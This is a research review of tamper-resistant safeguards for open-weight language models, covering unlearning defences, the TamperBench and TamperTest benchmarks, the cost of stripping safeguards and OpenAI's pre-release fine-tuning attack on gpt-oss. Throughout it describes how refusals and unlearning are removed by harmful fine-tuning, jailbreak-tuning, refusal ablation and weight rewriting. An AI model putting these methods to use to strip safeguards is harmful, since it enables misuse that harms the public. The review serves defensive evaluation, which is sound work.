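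In an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, the model could learn to classify news stories with 82.0% accuracy after ordinary gradient-based unlearning. Adding the defence with the old model as its standard cut this to 78.9%, while the update-matched version raised it to 85.2%. Both versions roughly halved the recovery of forgotten answers. So a defence can do equally well on a relearning test whether or not it has harmed the model's ability to learn, which was also the worry about TAR.

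Most of the results come from TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The forget set held 40 questions with answers, and the attacker retrained the model on a tenth of such material, at most four examples. The score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and mismatched answers score about 20%. On Llama-3.2-3B, adding update-matched unlearning to RMU lowered the score after this attack from 88% to 52%. Negative preference optimisation alone kept the score at 18%, and adding update-matched unlearning lowered it to 15%. The choice of unlearning method therefore affected the score more than adding the defence did.

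Li, Tao and colleagues also tested unlearning of facts about real people, which was useful because Deeb and Roger had found invented facts easier to unlearn than knowledge from pretraining. On the facts about real people, with the same model and RMU, recovery fell from 53% to 16%. They also report lower recovery on WMDP.

The simulated attacks use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which TAR's training left out, so this is close to the fix that Tamirisa and colleagues had in mind. But the models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the inventors tested on only one of them attacks that change all the weights.

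### Changing how the weights move

Spectral unlearning, from November 2026, keeps the existing unlearning losses and changes the rule for updating the weights. A model stores most of its weights in matrices, but standard training programs adjust each number separately. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, treat each matrix as a whole. They factor its gradient as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ describe a set of directions and $\Sigma$ gives the gradient's strength in each. They then discard the strengths:

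$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^\top$$

where $W_t$ is the matrix at step $t$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the gradient has strength 9 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a plain gradient step moves the weights 90 times as far in the first, while a spectral step moves them equally far in both. Computing the factors exactly would take too long for a large model, so the method uses approximations.

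Spectral updates mainly help a model forget hazardous knowledge while keeping general knowledge, rather than resist tampering. On Zephyr-7B, adding them to a gradient-based method lowered the WMDP biology score from 29.2% to 27.9% and raised the general knowledge score from 45.3% to 50.8%. Adding them to RMU changed both scores by a point or less.

Choi and colleagues also ran one small relearning test on TOFU. After unlearning a tenth of the dataset from a model, they fine-tuned it on a tenth of the unlearned data and measured how easily the opening words of an answer brought back the rest. Spectral updates made recovery harder for all three unlearning methods they tried. They attribute this to the updates pushing the model's activations further from where they began, so an attacker has to move them further to undo the unlearning. They ran no relearning test on WMDP, and the TOFU result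 concerns invented facts in a model of at most 3 billion parameters.

### Broken, hidden or gone

These methods protect a model in different ways, and none has yet passed a demanding outside test.

| Method | How it probably protects the model | Largest model in the relearning tests described here | Tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | Harmful training damages the whole model | 7 billion parameters, BeaverTails | Two similar methods, which mostly failed |
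| Layered unlearning | Hides knowledge behind several inhibitors | 7 billion, WMDP | None reported |
| Distillation after unlearning | May leave knowledge behind in the old weights | 2 billion, WMDP | None reported |
| Update-matched unlearning | Keeps knowledge hidden after simulated attacks | 4 billion, TOFU and facts about real people | None reported |
| Spectral unlearning | Hides knowledge further from its starting point | At most 3 billion, TOFU | None reported |

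As with TAR, a strong attack on a model protected by SEAM breaks the model. This similarity is worrying because attackers defeated TAR by starting more gently, and the one attack that defeated SEAM by its own criterion was the gentlest tested. However, SEAM also kept harmfulness low in many runs that left the model working, which is an advantage over TAR.

An obvious next test for the methods that target knowledge is fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text, which O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood and RMU did not. Update-matched unlearning has had a first test of this kind. After training on 1,000 ordinary instructions, its models recovered almost none of the TOFU answers, but most of the unlearned models without the defence also recovered little. Harmless training did bring back facts about real people, and there the defence cut recovery from 33% to 10% in Llama-3.2-3B models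 that had undergone gradient-based unlearning. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the facts are gone or the defence hides them well enough to survive a short attack.

Distillation is the defence with the strongest case for removing knowledge, because a newly initialised student model never receives the old weights. But the best evidence for it comes from removing Korean and arithmetic from very small models, and the version tested on weapons-related knowledge kept three quarters of the value of each original weight.

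## Shared benchmarks of tamper resistance, 2026

Nobody can rank the defences of 2025 and 2026 from their developers' own papers, because the developers used different measures. SEAM's developers reported the harmfulness of answers after 250 steps, those of layered unlearning reported WMDP scores, and those of update-matched unlearning reported how much of a forgotten answer came back. Older defences are no easier to compare. According to Hossain and colleagues, Vaccine's developers measured safety on BeaverTails, those of TAR and circuit breaking used a different test, and none of them used StrongREJECT. Researchers also have no agreed unit for the length of an attack, and Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing power and effort as alternatives. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes the same problem in fine-tuning research in general.

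Two shared benchmarks, TamperBench and TamperTest, appeared in 2026. Both tested many models against the same attacks, and neither found a defence that made a model hard to misuse while leaving it useful.

### How TamperBench works

Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench on 5 February 2026 and later revised it with stronger attacks. It covers 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a built-in defence, tested using weights published by each defence's developers. The defences are TAR, circuit breaking, Triplet (which extends circuit breaking), LAT (which trains a model while disturbing its activations) and ReFAT (which simulates an attack on the model's internal signal for refusing).

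Each model undergoes nine kinds of tampering. Two simulate accidental tampering through ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text. Six deliberately fine-tune the model for harm. Three of these six are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with requests presented in a particular way. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights.

A search program tries 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with one of eight fine-tuning attacks, using earlier results to choose new combinations. This produces 6,720 attacked models. A ninth attack used only one fixed configuration because each run required seven to eight times the resources, so its results probably understate what it can do.

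The worst case for a model with released weights $\theta$ is then

$$\max_{a,\,h}\ S(\theta_{a,h}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta_{a,h}) \ge 0.9\, U(\theta)$$

where $\theta_{a,h}$ are the weights after attack $a$ with settings $h$, $S$ is the StrongREJECT score, and $U$ is the score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam with up to ten options per question. If a model starts at 0.45 on the exam, an attack that leaves it at 0.42 counts and one that leaves it at 0.30 doesn't, however harmful the result. The limit matters in practice. When the testers dropped it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after one of the attacks had lost about 0.41 of its exam accuracy, so it would comply with requests but could hardly help anyone.

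The exam is a weak point because the testers used only 140 questions to save computation. A model that starts at 0.45 answers 63 correctly and is allowed to lose six, a difference that can easily arise by chance. The search also looks only for harmfulness and applies the capability limit afterwards, so some of the 40 tries are wasted on models that fail the limit. An attacker who searched for harmfulness and capability together might get better results than the benchmark reports.

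### Every model had a successful attack

All 21 models had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. In initial tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters looked no better.

Some of the smallest models seemed slightly safer, but mostly because they were less capable. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%). The smaller model gave vaguer and less convincing answers.

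Ordinary post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, had no consistent effect either. On a second scoring method that Hossain and colleagues used as a check, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.62 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.75 for its raw version. The post-trained version of the smallest Llama model scored higher than the raw one, at 0.74 compared with 0.57. Post-training had apparently made the Llama models better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

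TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst case by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model. It also preserved more refusals than any other released defence. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored 0.45. Guessing scores about 0.10, so TAR removed roughly three quarters of the model's margin over guessing. Part of the drop was a formatting problem, since the model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers. A more lenient grader raised its score to 0.24, still far below the others.

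TAR's low starting score may also have made it look more durable than it is. A model that answers 25 of 140 questions correctly can lose only two correct answers before an attack breaks the capability rule. Some successful attacks on TAR could have been excluded because the model got a couple of answers wrong by chance.

In the February version of TamperBench, most of the data in the jailbreak-tuning attacks was harmless, as if the attacker had to get past a company's filters. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to hide harmful data, so the later version used only harmful data in these attacks. It also used many more examples in the direct harmful attacks. In the later version, TAR's reduction of the worst-case score shrank from 0.21 to 0.12, and the lowest worst-case score among the 21 models rose from just over 0.68 to over 0.74.

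Triplet's advantage shrank more. In February, Hossain and colleagues called it a leading defence because it lowered the average score after malicious attacks by 0.25, although its worst case was only 0.01 better than the undefended model's. In the later version, the second grader gave it an average of 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The change of grader may explain some of the difference, but the loss of most of the advantage fits the history of this field, in which defences look good until someone strengthens the attack.

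### Seven defences rebuilt from their papers

Only a few defences have published weights, so Hossain and colleagues also wrote their own implementations of seven. They first checked each implementation against a limited test, often one from the defence's original paper.

| Defence | What it does | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Penalises the progress of a simulated harmful step | Harmfulness of 0.03 after an attack, compared with 0.18 undefended |
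| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | 0.37 after an attack, compared with 0.58 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated attacks | 0.717 on average over five attacks, compared with 0.760 |
| CRL, the method behind Triplet | Groups the activations of harmful prompts together | Success of automated jailbreak prompts fell from 15% to 5% |
| SDD | Answers harmful requests with irrelevant text | Withstood fine-tuning on ten examples |
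| T-Vaccine | Trains refusals while disturbing selected layers | 7% harmful answers when a tenth of the attack data was harmful |
| RSN-Tune | Retrains only neurons linked to safety | No benefit, and none with the developers' own code |

Six of the seven worked to some degree in these checks. Against TamperBench's full attacks they mostly failed.

CTRL and T-Vaccine each also lowered Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to about 0.08, which is no better than guessing. The CTRL method itself probably didn't cause the drop, because plain training on the same data did similar damage.

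A rebuilt defence can fail because the testers rebuilt it incorrectly. Qi and colleagues did not face this risk in 2024 because they attacked the developers' own releases. The testers had to depart from the papers in places. For example, SDD had little effect until they trained it with a much higher learning rate than its paper recommends. The checks make serious errors less likely, but a developer could reasonably ask for a re-test with better settings.

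### Defences against a weaker attacker

Hossain and colleagues then tested the defences against a weaker attack, with much better results. They limited the attack to at most 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. They also tuned the defences, trying 30 combinations of settings for Booster and for a simplified TAR whose simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64. On Qwen3-8B, the weaker attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness to 0.56, but with a tuned Booster, harmfulness reached only 0.07.

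This is a large effect, and the situation it applies to is probably common. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 customer conversations, 20 of which happen to contain harmful material. The company isn't trying to remove the safeguard and will stop training once the model does its job. It would be embarrassed if the model started helping with crimes, and a defence like Booster could prevent that.

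Fine-tuning on harmless text alone can make a model without such a defence harmful. In TamperBench's February results, it brought Qwen3-8B to an average harmfulness score of 0.34 and versions of Llama-3-8B to between 0.41 and 0.62. These figures somewhat overstate the risk of this happening by accident, because the search program picked the most harmful of 40 tries, whereas an honest user makes a few tries and picks the most useful.

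The result is much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. The tuning tested each version of a defence against one fixed attack, the one that had worked best on the undefended model. In reality, attackers can choose their attack after the defence is fixed, including how long to fine-tune and what share of the data is harmful. Using a small share doesn't reliably weaken an attack. In the February version, jailbreak-tuning with 2% harmful data was typically the most severe attack. The short run may have done more than the small share to weaken the attack used here.

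Zloczower and colleagues also tested Booster against a stronger, longer attack, and it was one of the six defences that mostly failed. They tuned the settings of four of the other defences but not Booster's, so tuning may explain some of the contrast. However, those four did hardly any better.

### TamperTest and the area under an attack

Most tests measure a model before an attack and again afterwards. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, object that this treats a model that holds out for 400 steps and one that fails at step 50 as equals if both end up in the same state. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps, test it every 100 steps, and combine the results in what they call the tamper resistance integral:

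$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\; dt$$

Here $t$ is the step and $T$ the length of the attack. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. (The published formula omits the division by $T$, but the published scores evidently include it.)

Two hypothetical models both start with a safety of 0.7 and end with 0.3, while their capability stays at 0.6. The product of safety and capability falls from 0.42 to 0.18 for both. The first model's safety drops at step 400, giving it a score of 0.37, while the second's drops at step 50, giving it a score of 0.20. Multiplying also penalises a defence that increases safety by ruining the model's capability.

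Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models, averaging over four attacks adapted from the TAR paper. These are some of the results:

| Model | Tamper resistance integral |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, undefended | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, undefended | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B, undefended | 0.284 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

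TAR came last, and would still be last with the 0.161 given in the paper's text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. Both are signs that the model had stopped answering properly. A model that guesses on WMDP gets 75% wrong, so one would expect a safety of 0.917 from a model that often gives no valid answer.

LAT leads the undefended Llama by only 0.005. Changing the number of examples per step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, so the lead is well within the noise. The undefended model is also a slightly newer version of Llama than the one LAT protects.

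Oddly, two undefended models top the ranking of tamper resistance, probably because no knowledge had been removed from them. An undefended model's score depends mostly on its knowledge of biology relative to everything else. A model that scores 50% on both WMDP and the general tests throughout has an integral of 0.25, while one that scores 70% on both has an integral of 0.21. A better model can therefore rank lower without being any easier to tamper with, which might be why Qwen3 4B finished behind the smaller Qwen3 model. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest instead that Phi-3 is robust because it was trained on high-quality synthetic data, though they did not test this.

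WMDP is also an awkward test for at least these versions of LAT and circuit breaking, because models rarely refuse its questions and both defences mainly target harmful answers.

The integral is more useful for comparing versions of one model, with and without a defence that removes knowledge. Even then, it averages over the whole run, while an attacker can stop at whichever step gives the best model. TamperTest also uses fixed attack settings instead of searching over them, so a high score would be weak evidence of resistance to a skilled attacker. Unlike TamperBench's worst-case score, though, it records when in the run a defence fails.

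### Thousands of steps claimed, hundreds confirmed

Developers and outside testers disagree most about how much fine-tuning a defence can withstand. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to "thousands or tens of thousands of examples", but that the best result they know of from second-party tests is around several hundred steps. Ordinary refusal training and unlearning have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps, so outside testers have confirmed some progress, though much less than developers have claimed.

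The developers' claim is in examples, while the 500 figure is in steps, and a step usually processes several examples. Hossain and colleagues restate the claim as thousands or tens of thousands of *steps*, which makes the gap look larger. In the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, 3,375 steps covered 27,000 examples, or eight per step. At that rate, 500 steps would cover 4,000 examples, which is within the range developers claim.

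For TAR, however, both sides counted in steps. After the re-tests, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to "hundreds of steps", which agrees with Casper and colleagues' estimate.

Zloczower and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap. They examined fifteen defences and found that each one assumes a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. Nothing keeps the protection in place once training changes the model more than the defender assumed. They recommend doubling the length of the attack to see whether it succeeds more often, a check taken from research on adversarial examples. Most realistic attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

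Their own test contains one apparent exception to the limit of several hundred steps. VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness low throughout the attack, but it had already removed much of the model's general ability. Casper and colleagues had observed the same pattern in earlier work, where defences that survived longer fine-tuning tended to badly damage a model's knowledge and fluency.

The figure "several hundred" also covers only defences that outsiders have tested. Only its developers have reported testing SEAM, for instance. The true record could be higher, but the results so far give little reason to assume so.

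### What neither benchmark covers

TamperBench tests whether models keep refusing, and only a small part of StrongREJECT's questions concern weapons of mass destruction. This matters less because, across 48 pairings of a model with an attack, changes in the StrongREJECT score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with changes in a measure of willingness to help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the pairings in the same order.) The danger also depends on whether the model knows anything useful for such attacks, which neither measure tests.

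Both benchmarks also concentrate on fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because manipulating prompts or activations takes far fewer resources. TamperBench has one attack of this kind and TamperTest has none. Casper and colleagues say that pruning, merging models and compressing the weights can also impair safety, and they know of no study that has used these methods to attack tamper-resistant training.

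The most important omission from both benchmarks is pretraining data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, far more than anyone has confirmed for a defence added after training. Hossain and colleagues say their toolkit could evaluate these models, but they chose to study refusals. StrongREJECT would be the wrong test for the filtered models, which were never trained to refuse or even to hold a conversation. TamperTest seems well suited to them because it already measures biology knowledge during an attack, but Dahlgren and Muhamed only cite the work on filtering.

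The main outside evidence on those filtered models is therefore an October 2026 experiment by Rosati and colleagues. They found that rewriting a model's weights, without changing its answers, could erase or reverse most of the measured advantage of filtering. The rewriting takes one pass over part of the weights and needs no extra data or training. A benchmark that added filtered models but attacked them only as released could overrate them, much as TamperBench's February version overrated Triplet.

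## The price of removing a safeguard, and what developers test before release

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood an attack of 10,000 fine-tuning steps. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters for that many steps costs only about $200 in computing time. Casper and colleagues think such attacks may cost only "tens of dollars" and take minutes.

A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token, so an attack with 305 million tokens on a model of 6.9 billion parameters needs about 13 quintillion calculations. A data-centre GPU that manages 400 trillion calculations a second would finish in about nine hours and cost about $22 to rent at $2.50 an hour. Splitting the work among 64 GPUs would ideally cost the same and take less than ten minutes. Maiwald and colleagues' most expensive attack on a filtered protein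 model also cost under $80. The $200 estimate allows for slower code and a few failed runs.

An attacker may need more than a few runs, though. TamperBench tried 40 combinations of settings for most pairings of a model with an attack. Forty full-length attacks at $200 each would cost $8,000, although a sensible attacker would spend less by stopping bad runs early. For defences added after training, outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. If those steps are similar in size to the ones in a full-length attack, 500 of them would cost about $10, and 40 such runs would cost about $400.

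### Keeping the price up for three years

Mazeika hoped in 2024 to make removal expensive enough to deter most adversaries, without saying how expensive that was. Suppose the aim is to keep out anyone with less than $10,000 to spend on computing, for three years, while governments and companies prepare other protections. Released weights stay in circulation as computing gets cheaper, so the safeguard has to cost more than $10,000 to break on the day of release. The required cost is

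$$C = B f^{\,t}$$

where $B$ is the attacker's budget, $f$ the factor by which costs fall each year, and $t$ the number of years.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance roughly threefold a year. If both estimates are right, the cost of reaching that level falls about 4.2-fold a year.

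Breaking a safeguard today would have to cost about $27,000 with hardware progress alone, and about $740,000 with both kinds of progress. A price of $200 is too low by a factor of about 140 in the first case and 3,700 in the second.

The second figure is probably too pessimistic about tampering. Epoch AI's threefold improvement applies to training a new model to a given standard, where a developer can choose a better design and better data. An attacker has to work with the released weights, and each token still takes the same number of calculations. Better training methods would help an attacker somewhat, but there is no obvious reason to expect a threefold gain every year.

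However, neither rate includes the effect of better attacks. Four months after TAR's release, Qi and colleagues made an unreliable attack reliable by changing the learning rate schedule, which required no extra computation. A discovery like this can lower the price of removing a safeguard more than several years of falling chip prices.

### Are larger models more expensive to break?

The $200 estimate is for a small model. A simple way to extend it to larger ones is to assume a power law:

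$$C = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

- $C$ is the cost of breaking the safeguard on a model with $N$ parameters.
- $C_0$ is the known cost for a model with $N_0$ parameters.
- $k$ sets how steeply the cost rises with size. If $k$ is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to break. If $k$ is 2, it costs a hundred times as much, and if $k$ is 0, size makes no difference.

The value of $k$ that a safeguard would need is then

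$$k = \frac{\log (C/C_0)}{\log (N/N_0)}$$

For a model with 70 billion parameters, $N/N_0$ is 10. If the cost is $200 at 7 billion parameters, it rises to $27,000 at 70 billion when $k$ is about 2.1, and to $740,000 when $k$ is about 3.6.

The requirement is less severe for the largest open-weight models of 2026. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to its model card on Hugging Face (*Kimi K3*).

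| Parameters | $k$ needed if costs fall 1.4-fold a year | $k$ needed if costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.1 trillion (Ergo) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Two of the filtering studies give a first idea of what $k$ might be. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the compute needed for full recovery rose at least 28-fold while the models grew 20-fold, so $k$ was at least 1.1. Glarou and Jaggi found that larger language models needed slightly fewer tokens to catch up on medical text. Because compute per token rises roughly in proportion to model size, this implies a $k$ just under 1.

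With values near 1, breaking a filtered 70-billion-parameter model would cost perhaps $2,000 to $3,000, which is far too little. Such values might be enough for a model with trillions of parameters. But none of the models in these two studies had more than 3 billion parameters, so applying the result to Kimi K3 means extrapolating almost a thousandfold in size. The trend could also weaken, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples and infer more from related knowledge.

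It is also unclear which parameters $N$ should count. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for any given token (104 billion of 2.8 trillion, according to its model card). With $k$ at 1, the formula gives a price of $80,000 if $N$ counts all the parameters but only about $3,000 if it counts the active ones. The first price is well above the $27,000 target, while the second is already below $10,000.

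The number of calculations depends mainly on the active parameters, so the lower price is probably more accurate for computation alone. But the formula leaves out the cost of the hardware an attacker needs to hold the entire model, which is a download of about 1.56 terabytes according to the news site Forkast.

The starting price is uncertain too, because fully recovering the knowledge might take more than 10,000 steps. If the true price at 7 billion parameters were $10,000, a 70-billion-parameter model would need a $k$ of only 0.4 at the slower rate of decline and 1.9 at the faster one. But Rosati and colleagues' method of rewriting the weights before fine-tuning suggests a cheaper attack may exist.

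### The ceiling, and the attacker's other costs

Nobody would spend more to remove a safeguard than to train an equivalent model without one. The cost of that training therefore limits how much protection any safeguard can provide, and Henderson and colleagues' ideal self-destructing model would reach that limit.

The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, which limits how much a safeguard can add to an attacker's costs, is falling as well. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model, cost an estimated $10 million to train. If costs fell 4.2-fold a year, training an equivalent would cost less than $100,000 after a little over three years and less than $10,000 after about five. With hardware progress alone, it would take almost 14 years to fall below $100,000. Even a perfect safeguard on such a model could therefore lose most of its value within a few years, although algorithms tend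 to improve in jumps, so a steady threefold gain every year is not guaranteed.

For most attackers the limit is lower than this, because they don't need an equivalent model. They may want only one of the thousands of subjects a general model has learned. They also have no reason to pay to break the protected model if another open-weight model has similar abilities and no durable safeguard. If only one developer adopts a durable safeguard, the public therefore gains little protection, which weakens the case for accepting any loss of performance.

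Computing is only part of the cost of an attack. Someone attacking a filtered model needs good training data, though Casper and colleagues think it's unclear whether that is a meaningful bottleneck. Fine-tuning also takes some engineering skill, which AI agents can increasingly supply.

For biological weapons, a computing bill of $10,000 may hardly matter. Someone who can pay for a laboratory and materials can probably afford the computing too, and someone without a laboratory and materials is unlikely to produce a weapon even with a helpful model. The price of removing a safeguard should matter more for crimes that require only a computer, such as cyberattacks.

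### Measuring what lies behind the safeguards

If safeguards are this cheap to remove, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference the safety gap: a model's effective dangerous capability with its safeguards removed, minus the same measure with them in place. They estimate that capability as WMDP accuracy times compliance, so

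$$\text{gap} = a'c' - a\,c$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the released model's accuracy and compliance, and $a'$ and $c'$ are those of the stripped model.

The researchers measured compliance with 1,111 new questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, because existing collections mostly cover ordinary crime. An AI model wrote the questions, and the StrongREJECT grader scored the replies. Their toolkit removes safeguards by either fine-tuning or refusal ablation. Refusal ablation edits the weights to suppress the model's internal signal for refusing, and requires no training.

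For biology, they applied this to five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied much more often than the others even before the attack.

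The gap therefore grew with model size. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would have a capability of 0.52 and the largest 0.81. With safeguards in place, most models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between the 1-billion and the 405-billion model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern.

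A model that only guessed on WMDP and complied with 95% of requests would still have a capability score of 0.24. Fine-tuning made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though larger models lost less. Multiple-choice accuracy did not reflect this loss, so the capability score probably overstates how useful the smaller fine-tuned models would be. Refusal ablation left the quality of answers about the same.

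A small gap also doesn't mean that a model is safe, because the gap is zero both when nobody can remove the safeguards and when the model never had any. A developer should report both numbers used to calculate the gap.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, hope that a shared set of attacks will lead to sturdier open-weight models, as a standard set called AutoAttack did for image classifiers. But on a server with eight data-centre GPUs, their toolkit can only remove safeguards from models with up to roughly 300 billion parameters, so they had to fine-tune a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter model separately. Testing a model the size of Ergo would take more hardware or further compression.

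### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran a much more expensive version of this test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that attackers could remove the model's refusals and studied how dangerous the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, could then become.

Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, several thousand times the $200 discussed above. This attacker can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train the released one much further. The defences in the earlier sections claim to withstand only far less capable attackers.

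OpenAI's researchers first used reinforcement learning to train the model to stop refusing. The model produced its own answers, and training reinforced those that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model's general abilities remained intact. The researchers then trained for skill in biology, using specialist data and practice with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using competition-style hacking puzzles.

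They compared the results with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse requests, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The training considerably improved the model's performance in biology. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the human expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned model fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, it beat o3 on one, by a single point, and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On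 those, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

The cybersecurity training had little effect. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and in simulated networks every model failed every task unless it received hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once.

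Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance what open-weight models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison with other open-weight models is flawed because they fine-tuned only their own model for harm. It therefore underestimates the other models' worst cases, and the true difference between them and gpt-oss may be smaller than it looks. The study may also understate the danger from gpt-oss. The training data was fairly small, the tools were basic, and the researchers did not try restoring the text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, which they note might improve the model further.

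The claim that gpt-oss's data filtering was ineffective also comes from this study. OpenAI reused filters first built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. The two had similar general abilities, and after they were trained not to refuse requests, they also did about equally well in biology.

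This shows that halving some biology data had no substantial effect. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of removing dangerous text altogether, as O'Brien and colleagues did, especially since o4-mini's own training data may have gone through the same GPT-4o filters.

The study is in many ways a good example for other developers. In 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance had asked for evidence that a well-resourced team had tried to misuse a model and failed, and OpenAI's test comes close to providing it, although its own staff did most of the work. But the study's main standard for judging a release is what other models can already do. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add only a little danger and still lead to a high level of it. They also say that even small open-weight models may reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar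 pace, and that safe releases will then probably require new methods, such as TAR and self-destructing models.

### What other developers have reported

Few other developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues looked at organisations that released a language model in 2025 and selected the ten whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They then read the technical report for each organisation's most popular 2025 release, as of mid-October.

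| Safeguard or test | Reports that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Curating training data for safety | 6 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 |
| Testing the model under tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |

gpt-oss was the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Even the figure for data curation overstates what developers reported, because two of the six reports cover it in one to three sentences, and some describe later safety training instead of pretraining data.

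Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" of a practice doesn't mean "not done". But developers who don't mention tamper-resistant training may well not have used it. The methods of 2024 did badly in outside tests, and Casper and colleagues say private developers have limited incentives, since even a good safeguard will resist only some attacks.

Open-weight models have become much more capable since then. In Amazon's main comparison, published on 1 December (Amazon, 2026), either Ergo or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best open-weight score on each of the twelve benchmarks. On Amazon's own software engineering tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of two closed models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 (55.3) and Opus 4.8 (40.8). It is unclear whether Amazon or Moonshot tried to remove these models' safeguards by fine-tuning before release, filtered dangerous text from their pretraining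 data, or built in any durable safeguard. Amazon promotes Ergo as a model that customers can customise with their own data, so a defence that made fine-tuning harder would weaken a selling point.

Little has been published about the training of Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor. NVIDIA's page about the model lists the size of the training data, how Moonshot collected it and the properties of the testing data as "Undisclosed", so outsiders can't tell from the page whether Moonshot filtered the training data.

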